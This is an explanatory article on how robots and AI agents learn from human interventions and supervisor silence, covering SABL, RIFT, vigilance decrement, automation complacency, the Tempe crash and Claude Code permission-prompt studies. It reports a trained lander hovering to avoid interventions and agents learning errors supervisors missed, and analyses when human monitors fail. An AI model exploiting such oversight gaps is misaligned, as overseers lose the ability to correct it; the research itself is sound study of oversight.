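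Effort makes a large difference. If c is 1, a person stays silent 84% of the time when G is 0 and only 2% of the time when G is 3, a likelihood ratio of about 37. If c is 3, they stay silent 99.9% of the time when G is 0 and 50% of the time when G is 3, and the ratio falls to 2. A supervisor's silence is therefore much weaker evidence of approval if they have to walk across the depot to reach the stop button.

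G depends on what the person *expects* the robot to do, because Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people decide whether to intervene before seeing the action. This assumption seems realistic for a fast-moving robot, but it weakens their argument that silence means the action was good enough. If the delivery robot has kept to the pavement for weeks, the supervisor's silence as it turns into a garden mostly reflects their confidence that it would stay on the pavement.

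In simulation, the method did at least as well as five alternatives, including HG-DAgger, RLIF and Sirius. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to the model the method assumes, so these results don't show whether real people intervene that way.

### When silence means disapproval

When a supervisor has only a stop button, silence can be weak evidence of approval, but it shouldn't count as evidence of disapproval unless the supervisor stops good behaviour more often than bad. A supervisor who can also give praise may use silence to signal disapproval. Loftin and colleagues built a model that covers both cases.

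In this model, the trainer first judges whether an action is correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the trainer thinks the action is correct, they stay silent with probability μ+ and otherwise reward it. If they think it is incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ− and otherwise punish it. The probability of silence is therefore:

- After a correct action: (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−
- After an incorrect action: εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

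The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. The table shows this ratio for typical values of μ+ and μ− with ε at 0.05, and the number of training sessions in which people used each strategy. The first set of sessions comes from two studies with volunteers, and the second from eight studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks.

| Strategy | μ+ | μ− | Likelihood ratio of silence | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
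|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 93 | 613 |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 125 | 91 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6 | 7 |
| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

Only a punishment-focused trainer's silence is good evidence of approval, and people used that strategy in 13 of 955 sessions. Use of the other strategies varied more between the two groups, probably in large part because Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, where trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore bad. The categories are broad, so a "balanced" trainer's silence may still be slight evidence of approval or disapproval.

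A supervisor with only a stop button can't reward anything, so μ+ is 1. The formula then reduces to the earlier one, with 1 − μ− in place of w, 1 − ε in place of d, and ε in place of f. Choosing to ignore a mistake and failing to notice it both raise μ−, and the model doesn't distinguish between them.

Loftin and colleagues used the model in a learning algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). For each situation, SABL stores the probability that each possible action is the one the trainer wants. After every response, including silence, it multiplies these probabilities by the likelihood of that response and rescales them to add up to 1. It then takes the most probable action. The developer must choose μ+ and μ− in advance, and setting them equal makes SABL ignore silence.

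I-SABL, where the I stands for "inferring", estimates the trainer's strategy during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown which actions are correct in some situations, the algorithm can work out whether the trainer is silent more often after correct actions or incorrect ones. It scores each action as:

A × (rewards − punishments) + B × silences

B is positive if the trainer seems to use silence as approval and negative if they seem to use it as disapproval.

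In the second volunteer study, people taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from 12 points around the screen. I-SABL learned the behaviour perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. This is good evidence that a learner can use silence. But 62 of the 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy and none with a punishment-focused one, so I-SABL probably did better because it learned to treat silence as a sign of a *mistake*.

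The researchers also used simulated trainers to test what happens when an algorithm misinterprets silence. The table shows the average number of steps needed to identify the behaviour the trainer wanted.

| Simulated trainer | Meaning of silence known | Meaning inferred (I-SABL) | Silence ignored | Meaning reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | usually failed |

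Ignoring silence made learning two to four times slower, but reversing its meaning usually prevented learning altogether. This is a strong argument for ignoring silence when its meaning is unknown. I-SABL avoided both problems, but the test was easy because the simulated trainers followed its model exactly, including the error rate it assumed.

With real trainers, the error rate is harder to measure. Loftin and colleagues estimated it at 8.5% for the volunteers and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study, but they could count only mistaken rewards and punishments, because they couldn't tell whether a silent trainer had misjudged the action.

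### Silence can change its meaning

The same trainer may also use silence differently over time. One volunteer let mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned. After that, silence suggested that the dog had got it right, whereas earlier it could have been patience with a mistake.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's ratings of an action depend on what the learner did before. Participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal three times and rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The third walk always followed the same mediocre route. Participants rated the first step of that walk +9.8 on average after two bad walks, −18.3 after two equally mediocre ones, and −10.8 after two good ones.

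Participants rated every step, so the experiment doesn't measure silence directly. But if the boundary between praise and punishment moves as the learner improves, the range of behaviour that people let pass without comment probably moves too. MacGlashan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because the learner has improved or the trainer is tired. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that one likelihood ratio holds throughout training.

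In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, people kept to one strategy in about 85% of sessions. But these sessions were short, and a supervisor who watches the same robot for months has much more time to change strategy.

### Why reading silence as approval can still work

The Pac-Man experiment by Cederborg and colleagues seems to support treating silence as approval, although telling teachers that silence would count as approval made their critiques less useful. The researchers varied how the learning agent interpreted silence. The agent did best on both game boards when it counted silence as "good", using critiques from the first round, when teachers had no instructions about silence. The same was true even for teachers who had been told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better.

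In this experiment, "good" was the better interpretation of silence under both sets of instructions. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, wrongly cite it as evidence that an agent has to match its interpretation of silence to the teacher's instructions.

Cederborg and colleagues suggest one explanation, that people naturally use silence as approval and find it hard to do otherwise. But the researchers had made the videos by playing the game themselves, so most of the actions were better than random. To check how much this mattered, they discarded the teachers' critiques and marked every action as "good", then every action as "bad". The agent did significantly better when every action was marked "good".

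Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the quality of the play, whatever the teachers meant by their silence. The agent initially gave every action a 50% chance of being good, which was too low for the actions in the videos. Counting silence as approval raised that estimate, which would have helped even if the teachers had not been watching.

The agent also gave silence a lot of weight. It assumed that critiques were independent and that each had a 70% chance of being right. If it counts silence as a positive critique, five silences about the same action raise the chance that the action is good from 50% to 98.6%. For the depot supervisor who watches 30% of sessions, five silences in one session would raise the same 50% to only 58%.

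Cederborg and colleagues say that learning what people mean by silence would require tests in a range of tasks, including some where assuming that every action is good doesn't by itself help the agent.

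## What does silence leave undecided when the supervisor misses nothing?

Suppose the depot supervisor never looks away, stops every unacceptable action in time and never stops an acceptable one. In the likelihood-ratio notation, w and d are 1 and f is 0, so silence proves that the behaviour was acceptable. But very different policies can go uncorrected, and these may include one that keeps the robot parked at the depot all day.

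### Better than being stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot whose human can switch it off. If being switched off has a value of 0, a rational human lets an action go ahead only when its value is above 0. If the human does not intervene, the robot learns that the action's value is positive, but not whether it is 0.1 or 100.

The off-switch model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* has the same limit. Even if the person always picks the better option, their silence implies only that finishing the route is worth at least as much as stopping. A demonstration narrows down the reward much further, because the model treats the person as having chosen it over every other possible route.

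Supervisors also differ in what they will tolerate. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of three robots heading for a goal. One is about to hit a wall, another has taken a wrong path and another is stuck. All three are doing badly, but a supervisor who cares mainly about safety might stop only the first, even after watching all of them closely.

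### The geometry of avoiding interventions

Pronovost and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads the robot to take each action in each situation. They write d(s, a) for the share of the robot's steps spent taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting slightly less. The supervisor's strictness is φ(s, a), the probability that they press the stop button when they see that action in that situation. The policy's intervention cost is:

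I(d) = Σ φ(s, a) d(s, a)

The sum runs over all situations and actions. If the robot spends 10% of its steps in gardens, and the supervisor always stops it there and nowhere else, I is 0.1. Halving the time in gardens halves I, so I is linear in d.

The possible values of d form a solid shape with flat sides because the robot's movements are constrained. For example, it cannot reach a customer's door without travelling there. A linear cost is always lowest at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side of such a shape, each of which is called a face. The minimal-intervention face, D_min, contains every pattern of behaviour with the lowest possible intervention cost, which is 0 if the robot can avoid interventions altogether.

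The robot is on this face if it delivers parcels via the pavement all day, stays parked all day, or delivers until noon and then parks. An attentive supervisor's silence shows that the robot is somewhere on the face, but gives no reason to prefer one part of it to another.

When the robot can avoid all interventions, the face amounts to a list of permitted actions for each situation. The list excludes any action the supervisor might stop and any action that could make a later stop unavoidable. If an alley's only exit is through a garden, the list also excludes turning into the alley. Every policy that uses only permitted actions avoids all interventions.

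How much this matters depends on how much the true reward, r*, varies across the face. Pronovost and colleagues use this variation to define how informative the interventions are. It is the largest difference in total reward between any two patterns on the face:

Spread = max |Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) r*(s, a)|, for d and d′ in D_min

Suppose the best uninterrupted policy delivers 60 parcels a day and the worst, staying parked, delivers none, so the spread is 60 parcels. If the supervisor also intervenes whenever the robot idles with a parcel on board, staying parked is no longer an uninterrupted policy. The remaining policies might deliver between 50 and 60, so the spread falls to 10. Interventions are informative when they rule out policies that do the job badly, and a supervisor can intervene very often without ruling them out.

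When the spread is large, no fixed rule for choosing a policy from the face works for every task. The proof is that, whichever policy the rule chooses, another policy on the face differs in how often it takes some action in some situation. A reward or penalty for that one action is enough to make the other policy better. A better algorithm can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the interventions and has to come from another source.

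### The lander that avoided the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to fire its engines to settle gently on a landing area. They recorded an expert's flights, identified conditions the expert never entered, and wrote rules, including one on vertical speed, that stopped the craft whenever it entered them. The supervisor was a program that applied these rules throughout every flight.

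Pronovost and colleagues trained one lander with RLIF, a method from Luo and colleagues that penalises only the steps just before an intervention. The lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. This earned a perfect score because the rules penalised bad flying but didn't require the craft to land. Two landers trained under the vertical-speed rule also flew differently from each other, which Pronovost and colleagues attribute to the under-specified objective.

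They trained another lander with their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which penalises the robot for departing from an existing policy as well as for interventions. This lander also learned to avoid interventions, but while still reaching the landing area. It sometimes crashed under the rules about horizontal movement, which did not discourage hitting the ground too hard.

In another test, the rules called for intervention at vertical speeds that the expert itself used, so the program would have stopped even a good landing. RLIF again kept the lander away from the ground. RIFT's lander came down more slowly than the expert's and sometimes circled back to try again if its first attempt failed.

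In these results, the learned objective contains only what the supervisor tolerates, so all tolerated behaviour gets the same score. The supervisor wanted the robot to land, but the objective doesn't include that preference, so hovering scores as well as landing. Whether the robot hovers or lands therefore depends on something else, which might be the random start of training, the order in which the robot tries things, or another source of information such as an earlier policy.

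### How RIFT uses an earlier policy

RIFT starts from a prior policy, π₀, which might come from human demonstrations, training in simulation or hand-written rules. It measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In situation s, this is:

KL = Σ π(a|s) [log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s)]

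The sum runs over the available actions. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and very large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one almost never took. At each step, RIFT subtracts the intervention penalty φ from the robot's score, along with the KL divergence multiplied by ω. The weight ω sets how strongly the prior policy counts, and setting it to 0 gives RLIF's objective.

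The KL penalty can be split into two parts. The part with log π₀ works as an ordinary reward for each action, so the robot in effect receives:

−φ(s, a) + ω log π₀(a|s)

The other part is a bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an action that the prior policy often takes gets a small penalty and a rare one gets a large penalty. RIFT therefore treats the prior policy's frequent actions as evidence of what the task rewards.

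Suppose the delivery robot reaches the corner of a garden, the supervisor always stops it from crossing, and ω is 0.1. The table treats this as a single decision and ignores later steps.

| Action | Prior policy | Reward with ω = 0 | Reward with ω = 0.1 | RIFT's new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the garden | 60% | −1 | −1.05 | almost 0% |
| Keep to the pavement | 39% | 0 | −0.09 | 97.5% |
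| Stop and stay there | 1% | 0 | −0.46 | 2.5% |

Without the prior policy, keeping to the pavement and stopping for good are tied. With it, the robot keeps to the pavement, because the prior policy favoured keeping to the pavement over stopping by 39 to 1. Making ω smaller doesn't change this ratio, as long as ω stays above zero. Pronovost and colleagues prove more generally that as ω shrinks towards zero, RIFT's solution approaches the pattern on the minimal-intervention face closest to the prior policy.

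RIFT's ideal solution provably has a lower intervention cost than the prior policy, unless the prior policy already had the lowest possible cost. This guarantee doesn't cover how well the robot does its job. If the prior policy has a bad habit that the supervisor tolerates, RIFT gives the robot a reason to keep it.

### Tests with stricter and laxer supervisors

In another set of experiments, the supervisor was a program that knew the value of every action. It stopped the lander whenever an action's value was more than a threshold B below that of the best action. Pronovost and colleagues set B to 5, 3 and 1 to represent interventions with low, medium and high information, and tried prior policies of different quality.

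RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF across these conditions, with the largest advantage when the interventions were least informative. RLIF needed highly informative interventions to do well when it started from a prior policy that landed successfully about half the time. Both methods began training from the prior policy, but RLIF did not reward preserving what that policy had learned. The researchers chose the three thresholds based on RLIF's performance, so its decline at the laxer thresholds is partly built into the test, and RIFT's smaller decline is more informative.

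The clearest figures come from runs in which the program made no mistakes by its own standard. RLIF's landers succeeded 66% of the time, give or take 18 percentage points, and RIFT's succeeded 99% of the time. Pronovost and colleagues report similar results for two simulated walking and running robots. One of them bounced up and down and moved forward slowly when trained with RLIF, but ran faster and more efficiently when trained with RIFT.

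The best value of ω was higher when the interventions were less informative, as one would expect if the prior policy has to make up for the missing information. Settings within about a factor of ten of the best value worked nearly as well. But with ω at 100, the lander stayed close to its prior policy and did not improve. In the garden example, that setting would reduce the chance of crossing only from 60% to 59.8%.

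Pronovost and colleagues then looked for cases where RIFT should fail. They built a prior policy by training a lander from scratch with the sole aim of avoiding interventions. It landed successfully about half the time, much like the prior policy in the main experiment, but RIFT using this policy did no better than RLIF. The policy had learned nothing that the interventions didn't already provide. A random prior policy was worse than none, because RIFT then penalised the lander for abandoning random behaviour.

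Even the way the software records a stop can upset the balance between avoiding interventions and completing the task. If it treats a stop as the end of the episode, the robot loses any reward it could have collected afterwards. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues set the intervention penalty to zero, but the lander still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. They solve this by ending the recording at the stop but still counting an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

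### How far the results go

Pronovost and colleagues simulated all of these supervisors using an expert policy trained on the true reward. The simulated supervisors were generally equally strict everywhere, whereas people tend to be stricter when something looks dangerous. The researchers also made the prior policies for the main tests by copying demonstrations from that same expert policy, so each prior was an imperfect copy of the right answer, which is about as helpful as a prior policy can be. A delivery robot trained in a town where crossing lawns is normal would bring that habit to other towns, and RIFT would remove it only where the supervisor objected.

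The interventions have to be useful too. According to the researchers' analysis, a small penalty for interventions moves the robot towards the expert's behaviour if the supervisor mainly stops steps that the robot takes more often than the expert would. Random stops bring no improvement on average, and a supervisor who stopped the robot every time it was about to finish would make its behaviour worse.

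### When "good enough" is enough

Spencer and colleagues, who developed Expert Intervention Learning, are less concerned about what silence leaves open. They argue that there are often several ways to drive a car or handle an object, and that the user doesn't much care which one the robot chooses. A robot would have to consult the expert in every situation to learn the best action in each, but it can learn to act well enough with much less help. Siddhartha Srinivasa co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible because they apply to different tasks.

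If the true reward hardly varies across the minimal-intervention face, Spencer and colleagues are right, because any policy that avoids interventions is nearly as good as the best of them, and learning which is best would be wasted effort. They say their method succeeds under a similar condition, when the expert is consistent and the user is satisfied with reaching a performance threshold.

Their experiments met that condition partly by design. The small car had a reference path to follow, learned from one complete example drive, and copied the supervisor's recoveries. In the simulated racing game, the car accelerated constantly and had no brakes, so it couldn't avoid interventions by standing still. These features settled so much of the task that avoiding interventions was close to driving well.

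The same approach could work for the delivery robot if a dispatcher sets its route and speed and the supervisor only has to keep it off private ground. It would fail if the robot can also choose whether to set out. It is also risky if residents care about differences that the supervisor lets pass, such as how close the robot comes to their front doors. A bonus for fast deliveries would get the robot out of the depot, but it would favour the fastest route the supervisor tolerates, even if everyone on the street would prefer a slower one.

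## How often do supervisors miss what they should correct?

The depot example used made-up probabilities that the supervisor was watching and would make a correction. In real studies, the share of unacceptable actions that the supervisor corrects (the detection rate) ranges from over 90% in a short laboratory task to about 5% late in a coding session. Much of the difference comes from inattention and automation complacency, which are easy to confuse.

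An inattentive supervisor is looking at or thinking about something else. This can happen whatever they think of the robot, since even someone who distrusts it can lose focus three hours into a quiet shift. A complacent supervisor trusts the robot's record, and may be alert and working hard on paperwork that seems to need them more.

Boredom, tiredness and distraction make inattention worse, while complacency grows as the robot builds a good record and the supervisor has more other work to do. A break should help an inattentive supervisor but probably not a complacent one, who comes back trusting the robot just as much. Both problems lower the watching probability w, but complacency lowers it most where the robot has done well before, so the supervisor is especially likely to miss errors on a familiar street.

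### Long watches

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why the Royal Air Force's airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his test, a pointer moved around a blank white face one step a second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev reports in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times every 20 minutes, or in about one movement in a hundred.

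Participants missed many more skips after the first half-hour. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep early drop followed by a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Wartime radar operators lost about 10% to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. In one version of the test, participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. In another, Mackworth warned participants to expect more skips when a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but the warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the phone call as an interruption, like the break, and conclude that urging people to be attentive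 doesn't work. If they are right, phoning the depot supervisor may help more than telling them beforehand that the next street is difficult.

The decrement may be smaller than is commonly believed. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and almost all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. The number of signals people detected during a watch depended heavily on how many they could detect at the start, which few of the studies had measured properly. A blurry camera picture in which lawns look like verges could therefore lead to more missed corrections at the depot than a long shift does.

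Researchers still disagree about why observers detect fewer targets as a long watch goes on. Observers may become worse at telling targets from everything else, may want to be surer before reporting one, or may stop paying attention for periods. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies link the decline more consistently to the second and third explanations than to the first.

For a developer who wants to learn from silences, it hardly matters whether a supervisor misses errors through inattention or reluctance to intervene. Suppose a supervisor who always watches corrects 90% of unacceptable actions and 2% of acceptable ones. A silence then has a likelihood ratio of 9.8 in favor of the action being acceptable. If the supervisor's mind wanders 30% of the time, the ratio drops to 2.7. It also drops to 2.7 if they keep watching but become more reluctant to intervene, correcting 63%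 of unacceptable actions and 0.5% of acceptable ones. The explanation matters more for corrections. An inattentive supervisor's correction still has a likelihood ratio of 45 in favor of the action being unacceptable, while a reluctant supervisor's ratio rises to 126 because they intervene only when they are sure.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which a row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and participants had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows containing a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. Participants reported a smaller proportion of these rows when they were rarer. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that people require stronger evidence before reporting something they don't expect.

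People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is often called the rare-target or prevalence effect. The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. Participants searched cluttered pictures of overlapping objects for a tool, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

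Some of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key out of habit. People who hardly ever see a target get used to answering "no", and may notice the tool just after pressing the key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants take back their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. The depot supervisor has a similar problem if they recognise a garden a second after the robot has left it, because the log will still show a silence unless the software accepts late corrections.

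As errors become rarer, a silence is more likely to follow good behaviour, but less of our confidence in that behaviour comes from the supervisor. If we treat "no tool" as the equivalent of silence and ignore false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 1/0.07, or about 14, when half the pictures contain a tool, and 1/0.30, or about 3.3, when one in a hundred does. A "no" is therefore weaker evidence when tools are rare. Yet it is also wrong less often, 0.3% of the time rather than 6.5%, because so few pictures contain a tool.

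### Reliable machines

Mackworth's participants did all the detecting themselves, whereas a robot's supervisor watches for the mistakes of a machine that is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this second situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

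The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures. This is surprising because some of them had a routine that was consistently poor. Steady performance seems to have been enough to make people check less, perhaps because it gave them no reason to revise their opinion of the routine.

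When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. A depot supervisor who only has to watch one robot may avoid complacency for a while, but a company with a reliable robot has an incentive to give that supervisor more robots to watch.

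Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. In their explanation, attention shifts away from the automated task. This can happen even while a person is looking at the right display, so a camera that tracks the supervisor's gaze would not detect every case.

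Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures don't necessarily show complacency. A person monitoring several displays ought to look less often at the reliable ones, they argued, and will miss some failures even with the best possible schedule. In their view, only someone who checks less than the machine's reliability justifies is complacent. This is a fair objection to blaming operators, but it doesn't help a developer who trains on silences. If the supervisor was watching another robot, their silence doesn't show that they approved of what this one did, whether looking away was sensible or careless.

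### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

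The driver made no correction for nearly all of that time. A log that recorded only interventions would show several seconds of uninterrupted driving towards a pedestrian. But the driver was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, looked up about a second before the impact, and turned the wheel too late to prevent it.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's distraction by the phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. The driver was probably both distracted and complacent, since few people would watch television at the wheel if they expected to have to take over.

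The driver's eyes were off the road for about a third of the trip. With the garden example's values for a watching supervisor (d = 0.9 and f = 0.02), a silence at a random moment in the drive has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. A silence during a glance at the phone has a ratio of 1, however long the glance lasts. An intervention log doesn't distinguish silences when the driver was watching from silences when they weren't, so a developer who used the average ratio for both would be too cautious about the driving the driver saw and too confident about the rest.

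### Approving without reading

Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a user, work in consent mode, asking permission before they run a command. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, so consent mode may not fully avoid the problem of silence.

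A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users miss commands they should reject. If 3% of commands were objectionable, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. However, users may have good reasons to reject many more plans than commands, because they can disagree with a plan about how to do the work.

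An experiment gives better evidence because its designers planted a known error. Through a research vendor, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command.

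Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could also be complacency, since by then the testers had seen dozens of harmless requests in a row. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

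Anthropic has an interest in these results. In the announcement, it explains why its own automated reviewer will replace most permission prompts, and the case for that change is stronger the worse people are at reviewing commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful than ordinary users, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The general finding is believable because it agrees with laboratory research on rare targets and long periods of monitoring, but the detection rate for programmers in general could differ from 13.6%.

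A click on "approve" is little better evidence than silence if the person clicks by reflex, even though it is the kind of explicit act that European data-protection law requires in place of silence. If reviewers who approve 86.4% of dangerous commands also approve every harmless one, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 1/0.864, or about 1.16. The table applies the same calculation to the early and late figures, for a command with a 10% chance of being dangerous before review.

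| Point in the session | Dangerous commands stopped | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance the command is dangerous, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 1.20 | 8.4% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 1.16 | 8.8% |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 | 9.5% |

These ratios are upper limits, because any needless rejections would lower them. For comparison, silence from the depot supervisor who watches only half the time has a ratio of 1.8. Whether the person looked at what they were approving therefore matters more for learning than whether the system waits for a click.

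Many users also skip permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used a mode that bypasses the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. These users approve whole categories of action before they can know what any particular command will do.

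### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, suggests that people don't simply stop supervising as they get used to a system. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

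Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. Beginners approve each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In effect, they move from consent mode to veto mode. If complacency were the whole explanation, interruptions should have fallen along with approvals, but they didn't.

But the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors, partly because an interruption is not always a correction. Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons for interruptions. In the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. The default settings also push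 beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are self-selected too, since anyone who found the agent untrustworthy could have stopped using it before then.

Even at the higher rate, users let 91% of turns pass without interrupting. Some of them are reading every line of output, and others are away from the screen. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Watching one of those longest turns would take longer than the half-hour after which Mackworth's participants began to miss things.

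In Anthropic's figures for its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Corrections equal errors multiplied by the detection rate, so the 39% drop could reflect 39% fewer errors, a 39% lower detection rate, or some of each. The higher success rate suggests that the agent did improve, but staff may also have been checking less, as one would expect when an agent improves.

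### When improvement reduces attention

As a system becomes more reliable, its supervisor has fewer errors to find and more reason to look elsewhere. The table shows the delivery robot at three stages of improvement, with 10,000 actions at each. It assumes that a supervisor who is watching corrects 90% of unacceptable actions and never makes a needless correction. The probabilities that the supervisor is watching are illustrative.

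| Unacceptable actions | Watching probability | Corrected | Missed | Likelihood ratio of a silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 810 | 190 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 1 | about 9 | 1.1 |

The number of missed errors has fallen from 190 to about 9, so by most ordinary standards the robot has become much safer, and a supervisor who spends less time watching it may be making a sensible choice. But the supervisor now misses 91% of the robot's errors, up from 19%, so silence that used to be fairly good evidence of approval is now almost no evidence at all. The training software receives only a longer and longer run of uncorrected behaviour.

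Missed errors can lead to more missed errors, because supervisors judge the robot by the errors they notice. At the second stage, the supervisor has seen 45 of the 100 errors in 10,000 actions. At the third, they have seen about one out of ten. Each miss makes the robot look better than it is, which encourages the supervisor to check even less. If the software also trains on the silences, the robot can learn to repeat the errors that nobody noticed.

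The loop does the most damage when conditions change. Suppose the company moves the robot to a town with unfenced lawns, where one action in ten is unacceptable again, and the supervisor still watches only a tenth of the time. The supervisor now corrects 90 of every 1,000 unacceptable actions. The other 910, nearly five times as many as when the robot was new, go into the training data as acceptable.

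A supervisor's attention can recover. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants whose automated routine kept changing remained better at catching its failures, and a few complaints from residents might prompt the depot supervisor to start checking the screen again. But a supervisor who receives no complaints has to notice the change unaided, and at this watching probability they catch only about one error in eleven.

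## What happens when the supervisor has too little time to react?

Even a supervisor who never looks away needs time to notice a problem, decide what to do and press the button, and the robot keeps acting in the meantime. If the correction comes late, the training software may attribute the problem to the wrong step. If the robot finishes before anyone could have objected, the supervisor's silence carries no information about their view.

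### Late corrections

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second and the supervisor takes 1.2 seconds to react. Each time the robot turns into a garden, it makes 12 decisions there before the supervisor stops it. After 50 such interventions in an hour, the log contains 600 unacceptable decisions made before the supervisor could react, and software that treats silence as approval marks them all as good.

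Only 1.7% of the 36,000 steps in an hour are mislabelled, so a developer who checked labels at random would find over 98% of them correct. But the mistakes cluster just before failures, when the robot most needs accurate labels. If the supervisor stops every crossing, the robot is on grass only during these 1.2-second stretches, so every example of the robot driving itself across a lawn is marked as good. More data doesn't help, because another hour of the same supervision adds another 600 mistakes of the same kind.

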